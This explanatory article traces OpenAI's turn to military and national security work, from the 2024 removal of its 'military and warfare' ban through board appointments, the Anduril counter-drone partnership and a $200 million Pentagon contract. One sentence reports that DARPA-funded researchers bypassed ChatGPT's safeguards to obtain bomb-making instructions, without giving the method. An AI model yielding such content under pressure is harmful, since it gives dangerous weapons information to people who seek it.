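# OpenAI's turn to national security work, from the 2024 usage-policy change to defense contracts

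## The ban on military use and its removal in January 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models. It began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and describes its mission as developing artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity. Until January 2024, its public rules banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Removing that ban cleared the way for defense contracts. By the end of 2026, a former director of the National Security Agency had joined OpenAI's board. The company also had a partnership with a weapons maker, an agreement to run its models on the military's classified networks, and a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025).

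OpenAI's usage policies are a public page on what customers may and may not do with its models. Most large developers have something similar. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make these policies binding by writing them into their terms of service or model licenses, and can then restrict or close the accounts of users who break them. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), a company that signed up for the service accepted the usage policies as part of the agreement, and OpenAI could cut it off for "repeated or material violations". OpenAI also trained its models to refuse some forbidden requests. Outsiders could see little of the enforcement. Klyman reports that three of the ten leading developers whose policies Stanford researchers catalogued in 2023 disclosed how they enforced them.

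Global Affairs, OpenAI's policy and government-relations team, is largely responsible for explaining these choices to governments and the press. Anna Makanju was its vice president in January 2024. The team also publishes under its own name on OpenAI's website.

### The old wording and the new

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's list of forbidden uses included "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI replaced this with a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The news site The Intercept broke the story within days in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The changelog entry for 10 January, which is still in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026),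 describes the update as making the policies "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance", and does not mention the military.

Under the old text it mattered what field a customer worked in. Under the new one it mattered what the use did. OpenAI published no worked examples, but the words themselves sort some typical military uses roughly like this:

| Use by a military customer | Permitted before 10 January 2024? | Permitted after? |
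|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | No on a broad reading, yes on a narrow one | Yes |
| Translation | No on a broad reading, yes on a narrow one | Yes, unless it serves a forbidden end |
| Cyber defense | Unclear, by OpenAI's own account | Yes; unauthorized attacks on systems stay forbidden |
| Logistics for a strike | No | Unclear |
| Weapon design | No, by name | No, by name |

The two readings in the first rows come from the layout of the old text. "Military and warfare" stood under a heading about physical harm, so a lawyer could argue that it covered only military uses that might hurt someone, and not routine paperwork such as a leave form. Most readers took it as a ban on all military use. Soldiers seem not to have worried much about either reading. The Intercept looked through custom chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were already using them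 to speed up paperwork.

The rewrite made the most difference in the fourth row. If an officer used a model to schedule the fuel and munitions for an air raid, the old text forbade it on either reading. The model has neither designed nor fired a weapon, but the raid may kill people, and whether this counts as using the service to harm others under the new text depends on who interprets the rule.

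### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI first explained the change as an effort to make the policy more readable. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, told The Intercept by email that OpenAI wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because ordinary people worldwide now used its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether the harm rule covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into systems without authorization.

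OpenAI gave its second account after the story was published, in a further email to The Intercept and in a statement that Engadget added to *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* on 14 January. The company said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission" and gave the example of its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. It said it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy would have ruled out such work, and that the update was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions".

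Makanju went a little further two days later, in an interview at Davos for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people had thought it barred uses they considered desirable. She also mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. She said the bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained.

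The DARPA project was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build software that finds and fixes security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with it. DARPA had announced it in 2023, so OpenAI had started working with a Pentagon agency while its rules, as Makanju described them, still forbade all military use. The Washington Times (2024) asked whether DARPA had broken the old rules and received the same statement about clarity. The question also concerned another DARPA program. In October 2023, Alvaro Velasquez, a manager at the agency, had told a defense symposium that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb.

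The two explanations are compatible, but the first seems to leave out the real reason. Making the page easier to read did not require deleting "military" while keeping "weapons." The second explanation is more candid, but it does not account for the full scope of the edit. One sentence allowing defensive cyber work, or allowing military work with OpenAI's permission, would have protected the DARPA project and left the rest of the ban in place. Dropping the whole phrase makes more sense if the company wanted room for military customers it did not yet have. There was demand. According to The Washington Times, the Pentagon had counted more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, although Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks also said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

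### The objections of Khlaaf, Suchman and Myers West

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the old policy had plainly ruled out weapons and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Since much of warfare is lawful, a policy based on legality permits much of it. She overstated the change on weapons, because the January text forbade developing or using them whether or not the law allowed it. Her reading is correct for everything else an army does, such as intelligence analysis and supply planning, which are legal and which no clause now named. Khlaaf also argued that biased and error-prone models would make military operations less precise and lead to more civilian deaths. Her argument concerned the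 models of early 2024, and it applies much more strongly to picking targets than to patching software.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, criticized OpenAI's distinction between weapons and other military uses. A missile works as part of a system that includes the people and software that find the target and pass on the order. She said it would be "disingenuous" to supply that system while claiming no part in the use of weapons. Some line is needed, since this reasoning taken far enough would make even army payroll part of the weapon. But Suchman was talking about command and control, which is closely linked to the weapon.

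The remaining rules were tested within three months. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon in 2023 as a way to help build software for military operations. One idea was to train battle management systems on the generated images. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft proposed using DALL-E to US military last year*, Microsoft said the idea had not been put into practice, and OpenAI had no part in the presentation. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesman distanced the company from the plan, saying it was contrary to OpenAI's policies. On that reading, the remaining rules were less permissive about command systems than Suchman had feared. But this was a spokesman's interpretation, which the company could change without editing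 the policy.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found the new language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. The same question applied to the old language. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, said publicly that the agency expected to use something like ChatGPT to help its analysts. OpenAI's policy at that time forbade both "military and warfare" and "high risk government decision-making". When The Intercept asked OpenAI whether the ban applied, for *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and would not comment further. Myers West said then that the episode showed the weakness of leaving companies to police themselves. Still, the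 old policy had given outsiders a clear rule to hold the company to, and the 2024 rewrite removed it.

### Pentagon access through Microsoft

In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, during the ban, through Azure OpenAI, the service Microsoft uses to sell those models on its own cloud. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes the report. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, which also draws on WIRED, attributes the disclosure to OpenAI employees and adds that Azure OpenAI was not subject to the same policies. Microsoft confirmed to WIRED that the service had been available to the US government since 2023 under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access.

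In June 2023, Microsoft announced that government customers could use GPT-4 and GPT-3 through Azure. The same week, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, had confirmed that the center would experiment with the models.

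Whether this broke the ban depends largely on what Microsoft had promised OpenAI. The February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", and a Pentagon researcher using GPT-4 was surely one of them. But OpenAI's terms bound the customers who signed them, and Azure customers had signed Microsoft's. Klyman found in 2024 that developers' public policies often did not make clear whether cloud companies had to enforce them, and that cloud companies' own rules did not fully match those policies.

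Enforcement would have been hard in any case. Microsoft let approved customers apply to have content filters changed and the logging of prompts and answers switched off. It recommended that government customers apply, so that no record of their queries would remain in its commercial cloud. With logging off, Microsoft had no prompts to check against a usage policy.

The experiments of 2023 were probably modest. Microsoft told WIRED that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025, and Microsoft (2025) announced only in April of that year that the Pentagon had authorized it at Impact Level 6, the tier for secret data. Anyone following the rules in 2023 was therefore working with less sensitive material, perhaps on the tasks Microsoft was advertising, such as writing code and summarizing field reports.

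Military use of OpenAI's tools through Microsoft grew after OpenAI removed the ban. The Intercept (2024) obtained a document in which US Africa Command described Azure, with its OpenAI tools, as the only cloud that could meet its needs. Foreign militaries also used the tools through Microsoft. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI systems in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

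The Pentagon could already get GPT-4 from Microsoft, so the ban restricted OpenAI's own sales more than it restricted the Pentagon. Removing the ban gave the department little new access to the model, but it allowed OpenAI to deal with the military directly.

### The wording since 2024

OpenAI set out its values for national security work in a separate statement in October 2024, without changing its usage policies. An edit to the policies in January 2025 clarified what the law prohibits. On 29 October 2025, the company made a larger revision and adopted one set of rules for all its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbade "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The January 2024 example had not mentioned procurement. The revision also forbade use for "national security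 or intelligence purposes without our review and approval".

That second clause restricted military use again, though in a different form from the old ban. It was stricter for a soldier with a private account than the January 2024 text, which had not restricted harmless military work. If the Pentagon was the customer, OpenAI now decided case by case, and the page gave no criteria for approval.

The wording now in force took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI left the sentence on weapons unchanged and extended the approval rule to "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes". It also explained that it may grant a particular partner an exception to "certain restrictions" after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The page does not list which restrictions can be waived, and it does not rule out an exception to the weapons clause.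 Approved customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and must respect the limits on mass domestic surveillance in the National Security Principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. The condition on force suggests that some approved uses may involve it.

The November text also says that a company must now get OpenAI's approval before its platform gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, which is the route the Pentagon took in 2023. This gives OpenAI a say over who resells its models, but the clause does not require resellers to hold their military customers to OpenAI's rules.

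## Paul Nakasone's board seat and the Anduril partnership

After OpenAI changed its usage policy to allow military customers, it began recruiting people who knew those customers. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board. By October it had a national security team and had published its case for working with the US government and its allies. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker.

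### A former NSA director on the board

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and head of US Cyber Command. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Cyber Command runs the military's defensive and offensive operations on computer networks, and the same officer leads both organizations. Nakasone helped create Cyber Command and led it longer than anyone else.

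Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) had set up the committee two weeks earlier under four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and given it 90 days to make recommendations.

OpenAI's announcement (2024) gave two reasons for appointing Nakasone. He would help the company protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. He would also help it work out how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on places such as hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention defense contracts. Its short biography of Nakasone described his NSA job as protecting the country's digital infrastructure and left out the agency's interception of communications.

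The first reason is believable. Foreign spies would like to steal OpenAI's weights, and few people know more about such spies than a former NSA director. But Nakasone could have advised OpenAI on this threat without a board seat, and the daily security work fell to Dane Stuckey, whom OpenAI hired as chief information security officer in October 2024 (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). Stuckey came from Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts.

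Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and now lives in Russia, saw a different motive. Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*, quoted his post calling the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Snowden wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director and told people never to trust OpenAI's products. He plainly meant surveillance, though he did not say so, and he offered no evidence.

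Nakasone's record gives the worry a firmer basis. In a December 2023 letter, he confirmed that the NSA bought Americans' web browsing data from brokers without warrants. According to Engadget's *NSA admits to buying Americans' web browsing data from brokers without warrants*, Senator Ron Wyden had tried for three years to make this public, and got confirmation by blocking the appointment of Nakasone's successor. Wyden's office (2024) said that agencies were in effect "using their credit card to circumvent the Fourth Amendment", which protects people against unreasonable searches. ChatGPT users enter the same kind of private information that browsing records reveal, such as questions about health. However, a board seat does not give the NSA access to their chats, and no evidence has emerged that Nakasone passed on any user data.

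Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine advocating military restraint, raised a different objection in *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*. It noted that OpenAI had created the safety committee after senior staff left over safety concerns, and argued that the company should not use those concerns to push the appointment through. The timing partly supports this, since OpenAI presented a former intelligence chief as an addition to its safety oversight when it badly needed to look careful.

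That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI has not said that the committee must approve defense contracts.

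OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists Nakasone as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and under the rules of the October 2025 reorganization he also sits on the company's board. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) still listed him on the safety committee in June 2026. He also founded an institute for national defense at Vanderbilt University. At a Vanderbilt event in April 2025, Altman told him that OpenAI "really want[ed] to engage in national security areas", according to OODAloop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*. Two months later, The Washington Times (2025) called Nakasone a facilitator between spies and AI makers. The newspaper gave no example of a deal he had arranged, but its description goes well beyond the cybersecurity role that OpenAI had announced.

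### Katrina Mulligan and Dan Driscoll

Katrina Mulligan had more to do with the contracts. She joined OpenAI in 2024 to lead national security policy and partnerships, and was the first person to hold that job, according to UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026). According to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, she had just been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. Before that she was a senior Pentagon official for special operations, and had also worked at the Justice Department and on the National Security Council staff.

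OpenAI wanted sales as well as advice. Lazzaro reported that it had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy quickly from private companies, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. The Pentagon then had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI, although its models may have reached the department through other contractors. By June 2025 Mulligan was working on four projects, with the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry. She gave few details, but told a Washington conference that OpenAI had to work with government to develop AI safely.

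OpenAI continued this recruitment on 2 November 2026, when it appointed Dan Driscoll, the former secretary of the Army, to the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. He advises governments and companies on using AI for security, with a focus on US allies. He also helps OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need.

Driscoll had left the Pentagon only two months earlier, after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, thought the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. In office, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software, which OpenAI sells, instead of commissioning its own. Officials who expect such a job may favor the future employer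 while in office, and they leave knowing what the department plans to buy. There is no public sign that Driscoll did anything improper. His new job's focus on allies reduces the overlap with his old one, but he must also explain the needs of security institutions to OpenAI's staff, which draws directly on what he learned at the Pentagon. Lee saw the hire as part of a trend of recruiting senior officials to strengthen OpenAI's business with government.

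### The case for national security work

On 24 October 2024, the Biden White House issued a national security memorandum on how the government should use AI for security and within what limits. Within hours, OpenAI published its reasons for doing national security work in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI welcomed the memorandum, including its support for more chips, electricity and data centers, which the company also needed for its business. It said the new framework could lead to more security work.

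The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can strengthen democratic values or undermine them.
2. Democracies should therefore keep the lead in developing it.
3. With safeguards, AI can help democratic countries protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent wars.
4. Supporting the United States and its allies therefore serves OpenAI's mission of spreading AI's benefits widely.
5. Some security uses fit that mission, and a careful review can pick them out.

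OpenAI concluded that it should take on security work case by case.

The weakest step in OpenAI's argument is from the claim that democracies should lead in AI to the conclusion that OpenAI should supply their security agencies. American companies already led the field in 2024, when OpenAI had hardly any military business, so a country can lead in AI without every developer working for its armed forces. The conclusion depends on the claim that military use by democracies protects people, which OpenAI asserts in the post without evidence. OpenAI also treats a democratic government as a safe customer, although the NSA's purchases of browsing data had become public only nine months before the post.

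Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ban, restated in the same post, on using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons", because states usually deter attacks by threatening to hurt the attacker. Good cyber defenses can deter an attack without hurting anyone, by making it likely to fail. But this argument covers only defensive work, and the post was not limited to defense.

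OpenAI listed four values for judging proposals: democratic values (protecting individual rights), safety (shielding people from harm), responsibility (using AI for the common good) and accountability (accepting oversight and clear rules). These values are poor guides to hard cases because few people would object to any of them. For example, the aim of protecting people from harm is a reason to help soldiers shoot down an attacking aircraft, but it is also a reason to refuse, since doing so could kill the pilot.

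The decisions therefore depended on a formal review, led by OpenAI's Product Policy and National Security teams, that checked each proposed use against the usage policies and the four values. The National Security team, presumably Mulligan's, thus helped judge partnerships it was also responsible for winning. OpenAI did not publish the framework or any of its decisions, although the post promised to help set norms "with transparency and care".

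The examples in the post were mild. OpenAI pointed to its cyber-defense work with DARPA, which it had already cited in January, to bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and to the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork. The company wrote that its models could in future help with scientific research, logistics, translation, summaries and the study of how to reduce civilian harm, but it did not list shooting down drones.

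### What OpenAI and Anduril planned to build

Six weeks later, on 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a "strategic partnership". Anduril makes drones, sensors and other military equipment. According to Oracle, Anduril's Lattice software turns thousands of data streams into a live three-dimensional picture from which commanders can direct operations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push into defense so far.

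In a joint release, which ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* carries in full, the companies said they would work to improve how counter-drone systems detect, assess and stop "potentially lethal aerial threats" in real time. They would explore how OpenAI's models could combine time-sensitive data, reduce the load on operators and give them a clearer view of events. They repeated October's argument about democratic leadership, but now named China as the rival.

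A counter-drone system first has to find a small object in the sky. Radar, cameras and radio receivers all help, but each has blind spots. A small drone can look like a bird on radar, and a radio receiver can't detect a drone that flies a preset route without transmitting. Software merges the readings into a track, which shows where the object is and where it is heading. The operators or the software must judge whether it is hostile and how urgent the threat is. They then respond by jamming the drone's control signal or navigation, or by destroying it with a gun, missile, laser or another drone.

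The operator has little time to decide. A drone flying at 30 meters per second will reach a base 100 seconds after radar detects it three kilometers away. If the sensors need 20 seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach the drone, the operator has at most 50 seconds to decide. With ten drones in the air, the same operator has about five seconds for each.

A language model is better suited to assessing threats than to tracking them, which specialized software does faster and more reliably. It could compare a track with past attacks, combine reports from several sensors and give the operator a one-sentence explanation of why one drone looks more dangerous than another. Anduril seems to have had something like this in mind. A spokesperson told Defense One (*Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024) that OpenAI's model would help turn the data into something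 operators and analysts could use. But a model that gives a confident, wrong reading of a track could be worse than no model, because an operator with five seconds to act probably won't check its reasoning.

Training mostly on public text teaches a model little about how hostile drones behave on a battlefield, so the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and past counter-drone operations. They did not say whether this would produce a separate military version or who would own it. Bloomberg Law wrote that OpenAI would train its software "for these defense systems", which suggests a separate version.

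OpenAI and Anduril did not disclose the price of their deal. Defense One suggested it might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril was to gather and organize battlefield data. Anduril also had a $200 million Marine Corps contract for counter-drone systems, according to techyes' *Openai anduril partnership counterdrone systems* (2024), which took the figure from The Wall Street Journal.

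### Whether the deal fit OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited using its models to harm people, destroy property, or develop or use weapons. Read literally, they prohibited helping to shoot down a drone, because a drone is property. OpenAI could argue that its model only informs the operator who gives the order, but the same argument would allow a model that tells an operator which building to bomb.

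The deal is easier to reconcile with the ban on harming people, because drones have nobody on board. But the release also mentioned threats from "legacy manned platforms", meaning ordinary crewed aircraft, and if the system helped shoot at those, it would help kill people.

An interceptor missile is a weapon, and training a model to help choose its target looks much like developing part of a weapon. Whether it counts as weapons development depends on how much of the surrounding system the word "weapon" covers, the question Lucy Suchman had raised in January.

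The Anduril partnership fits OpenAI's usage policy only if there is an unwritten exception for defensive uses. Such an exception would be reasonable, since most legal systems allow force in self-defense. OpenAI could have added it to the policy in one sentence, and outsiders could then have checked later deals against it.

Altman justified the exception in the release by saying the partnership would "help ensure OpenAI technology protects U.S. military personnel". The argument is strong, though limited. Stopping a drone that is flying at a barracks saves lives and destroys only a machine. Better identification also makes nervous defenders less likely to fire on a friendly aircraft.

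The technology is hard to confine to drone defense. According to Oracle, Lattice runs Anduril's whole family of systems. Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. A model that helps an operator recognize hostile aircraft could also help an attacker choose targets. The companies described the partnership more broadly as covering "national security missions", and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* called anti-drone systems its initial focus.

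### Staff objections and what followed

OpenAI employees raised some of these points on internal forums the same day. The Washington Post reviewed their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes them. Staff doubted that the company could limit the technology to drone defense, asked how it would prevent use against crewed aircraft, and wanted more transparency. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another feared for its reputation. Some employees supported the deal.

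Executives replied that the work with Anduril was purely defensive. They added that democratically elected governments needed advanced technology, because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

Management had the stronger argument on whether democracies should have such tools at all, because refusing to help with defense protects nobody if a hostile state will build attack drones anyway. But the staff had also asked what would limit the models to defense, and in its reported replies management did not mention a contract term or technical control that would do so. In their joint release, the companies promised "robust oversight" and protocols for trust and accountability, but did not say who would do the overseeing.

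OpenAI went ahead with the Anduril partnership despite the protest. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google did not renew it. By late 2024, rival developers were also moving toward military work. A month before the Anduril deal, Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir.

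The Washington Times described OpenAI as still "busy at work" with Anduril in June 2025. Since then, the companies appear not to have published any product, test result or price from the partnership, or named a military unit that uses such a product. It is therefore not publicly known whether OpenAI's models have ever helped stop a drone, or whether Anduril has used them for anything else.

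## ChatGPT Gov, the national laboratories and the $200 million Pentagon contract

OpenAI expanded its direct sales to the US government in 2025. In January it released a version of ChatGPT for government agencies, and two days later it agreed to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In June it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, although the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million.

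### ChatGPT Gov

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for government agencies, on 28 January 2025. Agencies install it in their own accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whereas OpenAI itself runs ChatGPT Enterprise, its ordinary product for large organizations. ChatGPT Gov uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Employees can upload files, share conversations and build custom chatbots, and the agency's IT staff decide who can log in.

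OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) named four sets of data rules that agencies could meet more easily by running the software in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Impact Level 5 covers the Pentagon's sensitive but unclassified information. CJIS is the FBI's standard for criminal-justice records, ITAR restricts the export of technical data about weapons, and FedRAMP High is the strictest tier of the government's security program for unclassified cloud services. OpenAI was still working toward FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, so using Azure let it reach agencies sooner. It was also considering a version for Azure's classified regions.

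The Pentagon tried GPT models through Azure in 2023 under Microsoft's terms. This time OpenAI applied its own usage policies, but the agency hosts the system, so OpenAI would presumably find it hard to notice a violation.

OpenAI said that since 2024 more than 90,000 people in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent ChatGPT more than 18 million messages. They had used existing versions because ChatGPT Gov was new. That is a modest average of about 26 users per agency and 200 messages per user over roughly a year. The one military example was the Air Force Research Laboratory, which used ChatGPT Enterprise for administration, basic coding and AI education.

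### The national laboratories

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US National Laboratories, the Energy Department's research centers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft to put o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, or another model in its series on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the supercomputer. OpenAI's figure of about 15,000 scientists is the number who work across the national laboratories, not the number who can use Venado.

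Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and studying basic physics. It discussed nuclear security separately, saying the laboratories' program aimed to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI called this use "highly consequential" and promised "careful and selective review of use cases", with safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. It did not say who would carry out the review or what kind of project would fail it.

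Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national security first in its own announcement, saying it would use the models "to conduct national security research" and would move Venado to a classified network, a step OpenAI had not mentioned. By August the move was complete and Venado was running o3, a newer OpenAI model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the machine's new work would include studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work.

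The plutonium research is hard to classify under OpenAI's rules. The United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions, so the laboratories study how the plutonium in American warheads ages to judge whether old warheads would still work. OpenAI's policy forbade using its models to "develop or use weapons". Checking an existing warhead is arguably neither, but it helps keep a nuclear weapon ready for use. OpenAI could reasonably decide that understanding the stockpile better makes it safer. If its reviewers made that judgment, they have not published it, and outsiders cannot see which projects they approved on a classified network.

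### Lehane's case to the White House

On 13 March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its planned AI strategy. Lehane (2025) argued that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He said the government should make sure that "democratic AI" beat authoritarian AI. Axios (2025), which interviewed Lehane that week, saw a wider shift among the top AI companies, from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to promising to beat China.

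Lehane cited competition with China to argue for most of what OpenAI wanted, including federal protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. On defense, he complained that national security employees were largely unable to use AI. He wrote that FedRAMP approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for commercial security checks, and proposed temporary waivers. He asked for faster clearances so that AI companies could work on secret projects, and for wider use of other transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract for prototypes. He also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data for jobs with no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite images or "classified nuclear tasks".

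The Intercept criticized the proposals in a June article, partly reproduced in QOSHE's *Whose National Security?* (2025). The article argued that OpenAI had never reconciled its 2015 promise to benefit humanity as a whole with its support for American dominance. It added that the proposals did not contain the word "humanity" and that "democratic AI" seemed to mean little more than American AI. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that working closely with the US government was critical to the company's mission because the United States was "uniquely positioned" to shape global norms.

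Lehane closed by mentioning "AI that benefits everyone". But his export plan sorted countries into three tiers and barred the lowest tier (China and a few countries aligned with it) from "democratic AI systems", which would exclude more than a billion people. OpenAI could argue that everyone, including people in China, will be better off in the long run if democracies set the rules. Bourgeois's reply points toward this argument, but neither she nor Lehane made it.

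Lehane's list of democratic principles also included preventing governments from using AI "to threaten or coerce other states". He did not explain how this would apply to the Pentagon, which relies on threats for deterrence and which he was urging to buy more AI.

### The contract with the CDAO

Three months later OpenAI won a contract of the type Lehane had recommended. On 16 June 2025 it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing public-sector work under one name. The initiative offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov, advance information about upcoming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. The first new partnership under the initiative was with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office responsible for spreading the use of AI.

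OpenAI and the Pentagon described the contract differently. OpenAI (2025) said it would explore how AI could transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations", and gave three examples: helping service members and their families get health care, making data on programs and purchases easier to review, and cyber defense. The Pentagon said in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025) that OpenAI would build prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Most of what OpenAI described falls under "enterprise", the Pentagon's word for running the organization, and OpenAI left out "warfighting".

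OpenAI said that all uses had to follow its usage policies. One of its officials told Breaking Defense that these policies ruled out developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*). A CDAO official told the outlet that the office wanted "agentic workflows", meaning software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Such software could process travel claims, but it could also support a headquarters planning an attack.

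An other transaction agreement falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. This gives the Pentagon and the company more freedom to negotiate terms, and it attracts firms that have never used the accounting methods required of defense contractors. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order the finished product without holding a new competition. The Navy did this on the day of OpenAI's award, when it gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for ships' wireless networks.

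The drawback is weaker public oversight. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that these agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined 18 weapon systems that had used such prototype agreements, and the Pentagon agreed with its recommendation to start systematically tracking the production contracts that follow.

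### The money and the dates

The Pentagon may pay at most $200 million under the contract. When it signed, it obligated $1,999,998, about 1 percent of that. Citing the planned completion date of July 2026, Breaking Defense contrasted the deal with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often have huge headline values but spread the money over many years and guarantee only a small part of it.

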